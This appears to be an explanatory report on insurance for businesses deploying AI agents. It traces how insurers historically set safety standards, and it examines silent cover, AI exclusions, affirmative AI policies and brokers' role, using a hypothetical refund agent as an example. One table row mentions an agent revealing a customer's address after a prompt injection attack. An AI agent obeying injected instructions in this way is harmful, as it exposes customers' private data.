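Delay would achieve more if agents became safer in the meantime. Trout and colleagues report that each generation of models has been more accurate and better aligned than the last, but that reliability is improving more slowly than capabilities. A retailer that waited three years might get an agent that makes fewer mistakes, but then trust it with much larger sums.

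### Are businesses adopting AI agents slowly?

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. New methods may appear quickly, but turning them into dependable products takes longer, and organisations then need time to change how they work. In safety-critical fields, testing and regulation slow the process further. One of their examples is a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside test, it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool relied partly on doctors spotting the infection first.

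Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, grew by over 300% in 2025 and looked set to accelerate in 2026. This counts against any general claim that companies are waiting to see what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim about dangerous uses, which total spending cannot test. Anthropic's usage figures fit their claim a little better, since nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering and a person seemed to be involved in most of the calls. But the figures would look much the same whether hospitals and banks were one year behind software companies or twenty. To tell which, researchers would need adoption data broken down by what an agent can do without approval and how much damage a mistake could cause.

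The argument also depends on something slowing adoption. A hospital has to consider regulators, professional standards and malpractice suits, but a retailer may face few comparable checks before giving an agent access to its customer database, even though a bad mistake could expose thousands of people's details. Intermediaries could matter most in such cases, where the possible harm is considerable but no regulator inspects the system first.

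Many managers do choose to hold back. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which some 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. We cannot tell from such answers whether a project was a month late or never happened, and managers may prefer to describe a delay as prudence. *Scaling AI Agent Frameworks* (Daugirdas, 2026), a master's thesis based on interviews with people who build, integrate and use agents, also describes more ordinary obstacles: firms' data was not ready, their governance rules were demanding, and they were unsure what the agents were worth. They mostly settled for agents that worked under human supervision. The thesis rests on a small number of interviews, so it is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are.

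If fear of errors holds businesses back, insurance could speed up adoption. Trout and colleagues argue that it should, and cite another survey in which over 90% of business leaders wanted cover designed for frontier AI. If an insurer required the retailer to limit its agent's refunds and keep logs, the retailer could adopt the agent sooner and run it more carefully. If the insurer required nothing, the retailer might adopt it just as soon but, because of moral hazard, take less care than before. Adoption figures would be the same in both cases, so detecting the difference would require comparing error rates, such as wrongful refunds per thousand, at similar retailers with and without the insurer's conditions.

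## How did insurers come to set safety standards in other industries?

Insurers were attaching safety conditions to their cover by the 1830s, first to protect cotton mills from fire and later to keep steam boilers from exploding. In several industries these conditions grew into technical standards, some of which lawmakers later adopted. Scholars use the term "regulation by insurance" to describe how insurers reduce harm through their prices, conditions, inspections and refusals to insure.

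### Mills, boilers and electrical goods

Early New England cotton mills burned easily because lint filled the air, machine oil soaked into the floors, and workers used open-flame lamps. Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, spent money on fire precautions and asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused because it charged all mills as one class, so Allen was in effect paying for other owners' fires. He left, an example of adverse selection, in which safer customers leave an insurer that doesn't charge them less. In 1835 he and several other owners founded a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders.

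Allen's company and its imitators, known as the factory mutuals, sent inspectors to the mills and refused to insure owners who would not make the changes they wanted. They asked for heavy timbers, which char slowly, in place of thin joists, as well as pumps, hydrants and eventually automatic sprinklers. Members got back whatever premium the company had not spent, so each member saved money when the others had fewer fires. By 1895, installers around Boston were using nine different rules for the size of sprinkler pipes. Insurers and sprinkler makers met to agree on a single rule, and in 1896 insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA). Many states and cities later wrote its standards into their building codes.

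In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) says that mutuals account for nearly all the prominent cases of insurers acting as regulators. He argues that this is because a mutual's members keep the savings from fewer accidents, understand each other's trade and can put pressure on a careless member. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, but it did not pay for the research.

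Boiler insurance began after the boilers of the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamboat, exploded in April 1865 and killed more than a thousand people. The next year a group in Hartford, Connecticut, founded a company that sold inspection and insurance together. An inspector examined each boiler before the company would cover it and returned at intervals afterwards. For many years the company spent more on inspecting boilers than on paying claims.

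The law followed slowly. A boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, and two years later the state set up a board to write construction rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers completed a national code in 1914, almost fifty years after the Hartford company started. States adopted it one by one, and many let insurers' inspectors do the inspections the law now required. This made insurers regulatory intermediaries in Abbott and colleagues' sense, because they were checking compliance with rules that others had written.

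When electricity became a new cause of fires, insurers began to judge products as well as buildings. Trout and colleagues recount how property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894. UL wrote standards for electrical and fire-safety equipment, tested products against them, and let manufacturers put its mark on those that passed. No law required the mark, but insurers came to treat it as a test of insurability, and retailers and wholesale buyers asked for it too, so manufacturers without it had trouble selling. The National Electrical Code, which the NFPA drafts, later required certain equipment to carry a listing from an approved organisation such as UL, and that requirement is law in states that adopt the code.

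A new safety standard can quickly become a legal requirement. An arc-fault circuit interrupter cuts the power when it detects the kind of sparking that damaged wiring produces. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and introduced a standard for it in late 1996, and the electrical code required it from 1999. Engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that the device could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. It is unclear how much of that 27% drop is due to the device, because other house fires also became less common and most homes had been wired before the rule applied. Insurers can take little direct credit in any case, since they had stopped funding UL long before, but the organisation they left behind could turn a new device into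 a testable requirement within two years.

### Workplaces and cars

Before about 1910, an injured American worker who wanted compensation usually had to sue the employer and prove negligence, and often lost. Over the next decade, most states introduced workers' compensation, which makes employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault and generally requires them to carry insurance for those injuries. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* describes how insurers adjusted each employer's premium to its own injury record (experience rating) and advised employers on how to arrange the workplace and train staff. Insurers' inspectors also gave credit for specific precautions, such as guards on machines.

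Much later, in 1970, Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and allowed it to adopt existing private standards as binding rules. Within months, the agency had adopted many of them, including some of the NFPA's.

Car insurers had a harder problem because they could not see how their policyholders drove, but they could study the cars. In 1959 they set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which they still fund. It is now best known for crashing new models into barriers and publishing the results. A poor rating puts buyers off, so manufacturers redesign the car. The federal road-safety agency began publishing frontal crash-test results in 1979 and the IIHS started its rating programme in 1995, so the Cato Institute article's claim that the IIHS ratings are older is doubtful. The article also presents them as arguably better. In the IIHS test, only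 part of the car's front hit the barrier, as in many real collisions, and some models that did well in the government's full-width test did badly.

Insurers also used the courts. In 1981 the US government cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. State Farm, a large car insurer, challenged the decision, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified it. Airbags became compulsory in the late 1990s. The insurers wanted a law instead of requiring airbags through their own policies, because a single insurer that insisted on airbags would have lost customers to its competitors.

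### Operating theatres and nuclear plants

In the early 1980s American anaesthetists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine. In a typical accident, a breathing tube came loose or went into the gullet instead of the windpipe, and nobody noticed until the patient's heart slowed. Any one hospital saw too few of these accidents to learn much from them. Insurers had hundreds in their files, so in the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists persuaded them to let its members read the records of resolved claims for its Closed Claims Project.

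Anaesthetists visited the insurers' offices and recorded each case on a standard form. In an early analysis of about 1,100 claims, they judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries. Two devices would have been enough to prevent over 90% of those injuries: a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. The society adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986 and added both devices over the following years. Some insurers lowered premiums for anaesthetists who complied, and New York and New Jersey required monitoring in their hospital regulations.

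Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to bring about a sharp fall in deaths and with making insurance easier to get. However, a Danish trial of 20,802 surgical patients, which Moller and colleagues published in 1993, found no significant difference in deaths or serious complications between patients randomly assigned to monitoring with an oximeter and those monitored without one. Staff who had the device did notice many more cases of low oxygen, and deaths from anaesthesia are so rare that even a trial of this size could have missed a real benefit. Without clear trial evidence, the case for the standard rests heavily on the judgement of experts who reviewed individual accidents already knowing how each one had ended.

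Nuclear insurers had almost no accidents to learn from. Electricity companies would not build reactors without affordable cover, and no insurer would take on the risk alone. In 1956, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *About Us*, a group of insurers formed a joint underwriting association, which pools its members' money to cover such a risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 then made cover compulsory and added government backing. Each large American reactor must now have $500 million of primary liability insurance, according to the American Nuclear Society.

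The association employs nuclear engineers, who inspect the plants and recommend ways to make accidents less likely and less damaging. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes these visits as a supplement to inspections by the federal regulator and by the industry's monitoring body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout explains that the engineers' findings feed into a rating that can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. The ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with the industry body's safety index, which is normally confidential. So the insurers seem able to tell better plants from worse ones, despite having so few losses to analyze.

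Their estimate of the overall risk has become a favourite example among supporters of regulation by insurance. In *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), analysts worked backwards from what insurers charged. Suppose an insurer asks $250,000 a year for a policy that would pay out $100 million after a serious accident. It breaks even if such accidents happen once in 400 years of operation:

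250,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 1/400

Those dollar amounts are made up, but by Trout's account the real premiums implied the same rate, about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's main safety study, from 1975, had put the rate at one per 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' figure means an accident every four years and the government's means one every 200 years. Trout cites a 1992 analysis of plant records that found the insurers' figure more accurate for that period.

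American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 without another accident that damaged a reactor core. At the accident rate implied by the insurers' premiums, there should have been about ten. The plants may have become much safer, or the insurers may have been too pessimistic. Premiums also have to cover expenses and a margin for uncertainty, so it is hard to infer a probability from them. The episode is good evidence that insurers took the danger more seriously than the government's experts did, but weaker evidence that they could measure it.

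### Did the insurers cause the improvements?

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) reports that American workplace injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945, and credits much of the decline to insurers' inspectors and safety engineers. Most workers' compensation laws were already several years old by 1926, and the decline averaged about 3.6% a year, with no obvious break that would point to one cause. Over the same period, factories replaced overhead belts and shafts with electric motors, and fewer Americans worked in the most dangerous trades. The compensation laws had also made injuries more expensive for employers, which gave them a reason to prevent injuries even without insurers' inspections.

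The same article says insurers' crash ratings and lobbying contributed to a 90% fall in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. They probably did, but most of that fall came before 1960, and the IIHS was founded only in 1959. The article also reports that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have dropped by more than a factor of ten, "in no small part thanks to insurers". But the regulator tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, and the industry set up its own monitoring body in the year of the accident, so insurers, the regulator and the industry body were all inspecting the same plants while safety improved.

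Isolating insurers' influence requires a comparison group, so Moore and Viscusi (1989) compared workplace death rates across industries and states with more and less generous workers' compensation. Where benefits were higher, an employer's premiums rose more steeply with its injuries, and fewer workers died. Their estimates implied that without workers' compensation, workplace deaths would be roughly a fifth to a third higher. Deaths are a better measure than injuries here because higher benefits also encourage workers to report minor injuries they might otherwise have ignored.

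The law deserves at least as much credit for this substantial effect as insurers do. Moore and Viscusi compared high liability costs with low ones, not insured employers with uninsured ones, and an employer that paid its own claims would have had the same incentive. Insurers contributed by passing the cost on accurately. According to the Cato Institute article, experience rating seems to have improved safety mainly at larger firms. This makes sense because a workshop with ten employees may go years without an injury whether or not it is careful, so an insurer can learn very little from its record.

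Compensation could also make work more dangerous. The economic historian Price Fishback found in 1987 that deaths in coal mines rose after states made employers liable regardless of fault. Miners worked in separate underground rooms and were paid by the ton, and a supervisor might look in once a day. A miner who knew he would be compensated for an injury could spend less time propping up the roof and more time digging coal, and neither his employer nor its insurer would see it.

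The closest study to a clean test of insurers' own effect looks at petrol stations. Underground fuel tanks rust and leak into drinking water, and American law requires their owners to show that they can pay for a clean-up. Many states set up public funds that charged every owner about the same. Michigan's fund ran out of money in the mid-1990s, so owners there had to buy private insurance, which cost more for old or poorly protected tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) compared Michigan's tanks with tanks elsewhere in the Midwest that a public fund still covered. They found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, and estimated that this prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years. Owners mostly responded by closing or replacing their worst tanks before they leaked.

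A comparison group was especially useful here because federal rules were forcing owners everywhere to upgrade their tanks at around the same time, and a simple before-and-after count would have mixed the effect of those upgrades with the effect of insurance. But the study compares insurance priced by risk with public cover sold at a flat price. It shows that flat pricing encourages carelessness, but not whether tank owners with private insurance were more careful than they would have been with no insurance.

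Cohen and Dehejia (2004) estimated how insuring more drivers affected road deaths, using the fact that many states made car insurance compulsory between 1970 and 1998 while others did not. Deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point fall in the share of uninsured drivers, apparently because people who no longer feared a ruinous claim drove less carefully. The full effect is hard to believe, since it would mean roughly a fifth more deaths if ten more drivers in every hundred bought insurance. The estimate also assumes that compulsory insurance laws affected deaths only by getting more drivers insured.

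Cohen and Dehejia also found about 6% more deaths in states with no-fault laws, under which injured people claim mainly from their own insurer and have less right to sue the other driver. But Trout cites a large body of work comparing no-fault states with other states, which found no conclusive evidence of more accidents. More generally, *Moral Hazard in the Insurance Industry*, a review of recent studies, describes the evidence that insurance makes people take more risks as "rather weak". Moral hazard on the roads is plausible and has some good evidence, but the 2% figure is not settled.

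### Regulation or damage control?

Legal scholars have long debated these cases. The best-known argument for insurers as regulators is Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), which contends that insurers can regulate safety, sometimes better than governments. Insurers collect data on thousands of accidents because they need it to set prices, and they lose money if they misjudge a risk, whereas a government inspector does not. They also argue that competition helps, because an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premium by more than the precaution costs the client, and win business from its rivals.

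They also think insurers can be more flexible than governments. A government rule usually has to apply to everyone, including firms for which the precaution is expensive and does little good. An insurer can offer a discount and let each client decide. Suppose a sprinkler system would reduce a warehouse's expected fire losses by $3,000 a year, and the insurer takes that amount off the premium. An owner who can install and run the system for $2,000 a year will do so, and one whose building would need $8,000 a year of work will not. This works well only if the premium reflects everyone's losses. A fire insurer that covers a single building has no reason to count the damage to the house next door, although one that covers the whole street does.

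Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that most of what insurers do only limits a problem that insurance created. Suppose a group of uninsured firms has 50 accidents a year. They buy insurance, take less care, and have 60. The insurer then starts inspecting them, and the number falls to 54. The inspections prevent six accidents a year, but there are still four more than before the firms were insured. Abraham and Schwarcz call this damage control, and they think it describes nearly all the devices insurers use against moral hazard. A deductible, for instance, makes the client careful only because it leaves part of the loss uninsured.

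Most of the historical cases can't settle this, because they don't show what firms would have done without insurance. Trout, who sides mostly with the supporters, suggests looking at how careful firms were to begin with. Some could not pay for all the harm they might cause, some have overconfident founders, and some hold back on safety measures that would benefit competitors as much as themselves. Such firms take too little care on their own, so an insurer is more likely to improve their safety. Trout concludes that this is most likely for rare catastrophes, and that insurers add little where customers already punish a bad product. The research he reviews on pollution roughly fits this view. Insurance seems to reduce large spills and tank leaks, but may make routine pollution slightly worse.

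The two sides also disagree about competition. Ben-Shahar and Logue expect it to push insurers towards finding good precautions. Abraham and Schwarcz point out that an insurer that pays to make a client safer may lose that client to a rival, which can charge a lower premium because it didn't pay for the improvements. Competition can also undermine a requirement directly. In 1781, Philadelphia's first fire insurer decided to stop covering houses with trees in front, because trees got in the way of firefighters. Three years later, some homeowners founded a competitor that would cover those houses. The evidence in Trout's review mostly favours Abraham and Schwarcz. He cites research on building insurance in Switzerland, where some regions have a single public insurer, and it found that the monopolies spent more on preventing losses. America's nuclear insurers also have little competition. But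 monopolies have drawbacks for buyers, such as having nowhere else to go if the insurer treats them unfairly.

Another difficulty is that liability insurers can reduce claims without reducing harm. For example, a company that destroys records of its negligence is less likely to lose a lawsuit, but this makes nobody safer. Trout cites research on insurance against discrimination claims which found that insurers mainly coached employers on how to avoid being sued. Insurers that covered company directors often did little to prevent misconduct. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers may even want risks to stay high, because people don't buy insurance against a danger that has gone away. Other scholars dispute this. The boiler inspectors' company is a fair counterexample, because it kept selling insurance for well over a century as explosions became rare.

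On balance, Abraham and Schwarcz are right that insurance does not generally make people safer. But the fuel-tank study and the compensation research are hard to dismiss as small-scale damage control, and even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses. A lawmaker would therefore find it more useful to ask how the successful cases differed from the rest.

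### What the successful cases had in common

Five conditions come up repeatedly: a measurable hazard, data on past losses, inspection, clear liability, and cover that the buyer could hardly do without. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each case met them.

| | Measurable hazard | Loss data | Inspection or testing | Clear liability | Cover hard to do without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory mutuals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Partly |
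| Steam boilers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly not needed | Partly |
| Electrical goods (UL) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Partly |
| Workers' compensation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crash ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes, of the car | Partly | Yes |
| Anaesthesia | Partly | Yes | Little | No | Mostly |
| Nuclear plants | Partly | Very little | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fuel tanks | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes |

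Only workers' compensation clearly met all five conditions, so no single condition looks strictly necessary. Some can substitute for others. The nuclear insurers had hardly any losses to study and relied on engineers' visits instead. The anaesthetists had little inspection, but they had very detailed records of what had gone wrong and a professional body that could tell its members what to do. A success with neither loss data nor inspection would be hard to find, because the insurer would have no way of knowing which precautions to ask for.

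Liability law mattered less when insurers covered a client's own property, because a mill owner could claim for a fire without a court finding anyone liable. When the victims are other people, the insurer pays only if the law makes its client pay. Workers' compensation and nuclear law both made clients pay regardless of fault, which left insurers with fewer ways to save money in court and more reason to prevent accidents. Under a negligence rule, Trout warns, an insurer may help its weakest clients meet the industry's usual safety standard but resist raising it, because a higher standard would make all its clients easier to sue.

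An insurer's refusal has most force where the law requires cover, as it did for the tankers that carried Iranian oil and does for nuclear plants and most employers. Lenders can have a similar effect by requiring insurance. *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026) points out that Americans cannot get a mortgage without home insurance, although it also argues that insurers' influence on safety depends heavily on how governments regulate them. No law or lender required mill owners to join the factory mutuals. They joined because the cover was cheaper than other insurers' cover, and it was cheaper because the mills burned less often. A voluntary scheme like this attracts careful owners and leaves out careless ones, who may need it most.

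Requiring insurance is not enough, however, as the research on drivers shows. Car insurance has a measurable hazard, enormous amounts of loss data and fairly clear liability, and nearly every state requires it, but insurers did not monitor the drivers Cohen and Dehejia studied. Insurers had much more success making cars safer, because they could buy the cars and crash them in a laboratory. They can now monitor drivers too, with devices that record speed and braking. Trout cites a recent American study of drivers who agreed to be monitored in return for a possible discount. These drivers were safer than average before they signed up, and became 30% safer still once monitoring began. They had all volunteered, so the figure may be quite different for drivers who would rather not be monitored.

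## What do insurers and brokers ask of firms that use AI agents?

Insurers today often don't know whether a client uses an AI agent at all, whereas the factory mutuals sent an inspector through a mill before they agreed to insure it. In mid-2025 the trade association for underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a large specialist insurance market, surveyed 144 people who work there. It found that underwriters collected little information about clients' use of AI, and that most answers about the risk reflected opinion rather than data. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the survey to show why insurers struggle to price AI risk.

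### How much AI risk do ordinary policies already cover?

An insurer that has never asked about AI agents may still have to pay for their mistakes through silent cover, which is cover for AI losses under a policy that neither mentions nor excludes them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary business policies covered such losses because their wording didn't exclude them. For example, a policy that pays when customers sue over bad advice may apply whether an employee or an agent gave the advice. Insurers had the same problem with hacking about twenty years ago, and responded by excluding it from many ordinary policies and selling separate cyber insurance.

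Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was under silent cover. They cite a fact sheet from Aon, a large insurance broker that employs three of the co-authors. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* points out that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the report, certifies and insures AI agents. AIUC gains customers if businesses stop trusting their ordinary policies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* relays a Financial Times report in which some industry figures called such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

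The general claim is probably right. Gallagher's *AI liability not so silent*, from another large broker, also describes most policies as silent on AI losses. The 90% figure is less reliable, because nobody can measure the share closely while insurers don't record which clients use agents. The figure also doesn't show the total exposure, which may be too small to worry insurers much. The share may be falling, too. Rosanes reports research by the broker Willis, which found that during 2025 professional liability insurers moved from silence to wording that either accepted AI losses or excluded them completely.

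### Which policy would pay for a mistaken refund?

A business usually holds several insurance policies, each covering a different kind of loss. Professional liability insurance pays when someone sues over a mistake in the business's services. Crime insurance covers theft and fraud, and cyber insurance covers hacking and data breaches. *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, an April 2026 buyers' guide from the large insurer Chubb, matches common AI accidents to these policies. The table applies the guide's examples to the retailer whose agent can refund $500 without approval.

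| What the agent does | Policy most likely to pay | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a thousand refunds to customers who were not owed them | Crime or professional liability, if either | Many crime policies cover fraud but not plain error |
| Reveals a customer's address after a prompt injection attack | Cyber | Whether the wording covers this kind of attack |
| Invents a returns policy, and customers sue | Professional liability | Whether customers relied on the answer and lost money because of it |

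The thousand mistaken refunds are the hardest of these losses to claim for. Nobody stole the money, and customers are unlikely to sue over refunds they weren't owed. Cyber insurance may not help either, because most policies are written for losses from a security event such as a break-in. Carrier Management (2026) reports that an agent can cause a loss without a security event, by using access its owner deliberately gave it. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) adds that it may be unclear whether the agent counts as an attacker. So the retailer may have no cover for its most obvious AI risk even if none of its insurers has excluded AI.

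### Permission to exclude AI

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the wording that most American general liability insurers build on. General liability insurance mainly pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) lists three optional forms that ISO introduced in January 2026 for excluding generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work.

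The forms define generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from the Big I, an association of American insurance agents. This definition covers both agents built on language models and chatbots that only answer questions. Trout and colleagues find it workable for exclusions, but suggest that policies covering AI should treat agents separately because agents carry different risks.

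These forms would have little effect on the retailer's refund losses, since general liability insurance doesn't cover money a business pays out by mistake. They would matter if the same agent told a customer that a heater was safe to use in a bathroom and the customer got an electric shock.

W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for several other types of policy, including professional liability and cover for company directors. It bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS notes that a claimant would only have to allege that AI was involved for the exclusion to apply. If a customer sued the retailer in the mistaken belief that an AI agent, rather than an employee, had handled their complaint, the insurer could try to refuse the claim.

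American insurers generally file new policy wording with state regulators before they use it. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report by The Information that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damages. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

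An approved exclusion changes a policy only once the insurer attaches it, normally at renewal, and a court may later have to decide what it means. AIG has secured the option to exclude AI but says it has no current plans to do so. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer in the same article expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers might hesitate because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive to buyers.

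AI exclusions seem to be spreading. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, an Australian trade report from July, described commercial insurers as moving from discussing exclusions to implementing them. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports a similar view from Erin Kenneally, who says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally has a commercial interest, because her company sells underwriters the evidence they would need to price AI. There seems to be no public count of policies that contain an AI exclusion.

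CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important regulator of American AI, and that they regulate it by withdrawing coverage. The approvals don't support so strong a claim, because they show what insurers may do rather than what they have done. CSIS also reproduces a table, adapted from Aon's work, that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But a business needs only one policy to cover each risk, and many of those combinations were unlikely to be covered even without AI. For example, insurance against discrimination claims by employees isn't meant to pay for a data breach.

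### Caps and exclusions for agents

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified how their existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions, according to Carrier Management. Some have considered a sub-limit, which caps what the insurer pays for one kind of loss. Life Insurance International reports that the Financial Times saw draft wording from Beazley and QBE that would limit payouts for specified AI losses to roughly 10% of the policy's value. A retailer with a $5 million policy would get at most about $500,000 for such a loss. Beazley said the wording was still in development and not in any active policy. QBE said it was not retreating from AI risks.

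In August 2026, parts of the industry were discussing exclusions that would affect agents more directly. One would apply when a single model or platform causes losses at many organisations at once. Another would apply when an agent makes an expensive decision while working as designed, since some insurers may decide that this is not a cyber event. A badly judged refund could easily fall under the second exclusion, because it involves neither an attack nor a malfunction.

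Trout and colleagues think that excluding losses from failures of the underlying model is the most workable approach for now, because such failures could hit thousands of clients at once. But without proper logs, an insurer often can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the retailer configured the agent badly, so an insurer that wants to use this exclusion has a reason to require logs.

### Which AI policies require precautions?

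Affirmative cover explicitly includes AI losses and defines when the insurer pays. Insurers have offered it less often than they have sought exclusions, according to the law firm Fenwick, but several products are now on sale. The specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. Explicit wording reduces arguments about whether a policy applies, but it doesn't by itself make clients more careful.

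Other firms sell separate AI policies. PYMNTS reports limits from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Trout and colleagues consider the limits ten to a hundred times too low for the largest deployments. Even $2 million would cover about 4,000 mistaken refunds of $499, before any deductible, so the limit matters less to a mid-sized retailer than what triggers a payment.

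Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes three such products. Munich Re's aiSure pays when an AI system performs worse than guaranteed. Armilla, which sells policies on behalf of insurers such as Chaucer and Axis, requires ongoing assessments of the model's quality. Testudo's policy, launched in January 2026, focuses on lawsuits over generative AI, such as copyright claims. It is a claims-made policy, which means it covers claims brought while the policy is in force. It would probably cover few losses from mistaken refunds, because the customers who received the money have no reason to sue.

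CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley, an established insurer, now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of ordinary cover. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that a start-up called Harbor wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk.

| Product or proposal | What it does about the loss | What it asks of the client |
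|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | Pays if the system underperforms | An evaluation by Munich Re, in at least one case |
| Armilla | Covers failures such as poor performance and false output | Ongoing assessments of the model |
| Testudo | Covers lawsuits over generative AI | Mainly transfers the cost of a lawsuit |
| CFC's AI wording | Confirms that existing products cover AI | Mainly clarifies the cover |
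| Beazley's questions | Help it decide whether to offer cover | Answers about AI governance |
| Draft Beazley and QBE sub-limits | Would cap payment at about 10% of the policy's value | The cap itself requires no precaution |
| Harbor's plan | Would insure what monitoring does not prevent | Access to monitor and block agents |

Armilla's assessments and Harbor's monitoring come closest to the old inspections because they continue after the client has bought the policy. But testing a model does not limit what an agent may do with it. A retailer's model might judge 99% of refund requests correctly, and the retailer could still lose a great deal by letting the agent pay out any amount without approval. AIUC goes further by linking its insurance to AIUC-1, a safety standard for agents.

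*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that insurers should require sound risk management as a condition of full cover instead of excluding AI. An exclusion, like the EU's ban on insuring tankers carrying Iranian oil, leaves clients no way to get cover by taking precautions.

### What insurance brokers do

Few retailers could compare all these policies themselves, and one insurer may exclude a loss that another covers, so the insurance broker's choice of insurers matters. If a policy excludes any claim "arising out of" AI, the broker might ask the insurer to apply the exclusion only when AI was the main cause. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* warns agents not to assume that an exclusion uses ISO's standard wording without checking the form number and edition date.

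Brokers also prepare clients for renewal. Chubb's guide advises buyers to have their broker work through at least three AI incidents and show how each policy would respond, since many disputes arise over which policy pays first. Chubb's companion checklist encourages brokers to find out which controls insurers expect and whether these are implicit conditions of cover. Its advice to check for exclusions is worth following because Chubb is among the insurers that sought permission to exclude AI-related damages in the United States.

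Some brokers assess a client's precautions before an insurer does. *Aon launches AI Risk Diagnostic to help organisations manage AI risks* (Musselwhite, 2026) describes a service that examines a client's AI governance and controls. If Aon found in July that a retailer's AI agent kept no usable logs, the retailer would have months to fix this before its insurance renewal in January. An insurer that discovered the same problem in December might refuse to cover the retailer.

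But brokers have reasons to keep an insurer's checks light. They often earn a commission only when a client buys a policy, and a long technical assessment may delay or lose the sale. When insurers compete hard for business, a broker can take the client to one that asks fewer questions. Trout and colleagues warn that underwriters may lower their standards in such a market. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show that brokers are now pressing AI insurers to check less. Brokers that sell assessments, such as Aon, also earn money from closer scrutiny.

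### The refund agent at renewal

Suppose the retailer's policies come up for renewal in January 2027. Trout and colleagues are still urging industry bodies to write a standard application form for AI, so the questions will vary between insurers. Adapted to the refund agent, those that they propose would include:

1. Does the agent recommend refunds or pay them, and how much can it pay without approval?
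2. Which customer records and payment functions can it use?
3. What technical checks apply before the money moves?
4. Who is responsible for the agent, and can that person explain its safeguards?
5. Can the retailer show test results from before the launch and a log of mistakes since?
6. How often do staff overrule the agent, and can they return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong?

Insurers are already concerned about some of these points, including agents' permissions and the safeguards on their actions, according to CyberCube, a cyber risk modelling company cited in Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*. An insurer covering the retailer's directors might also ask about board oversight and model testing. Aon says both are getting more attention, according to TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny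 rises*.

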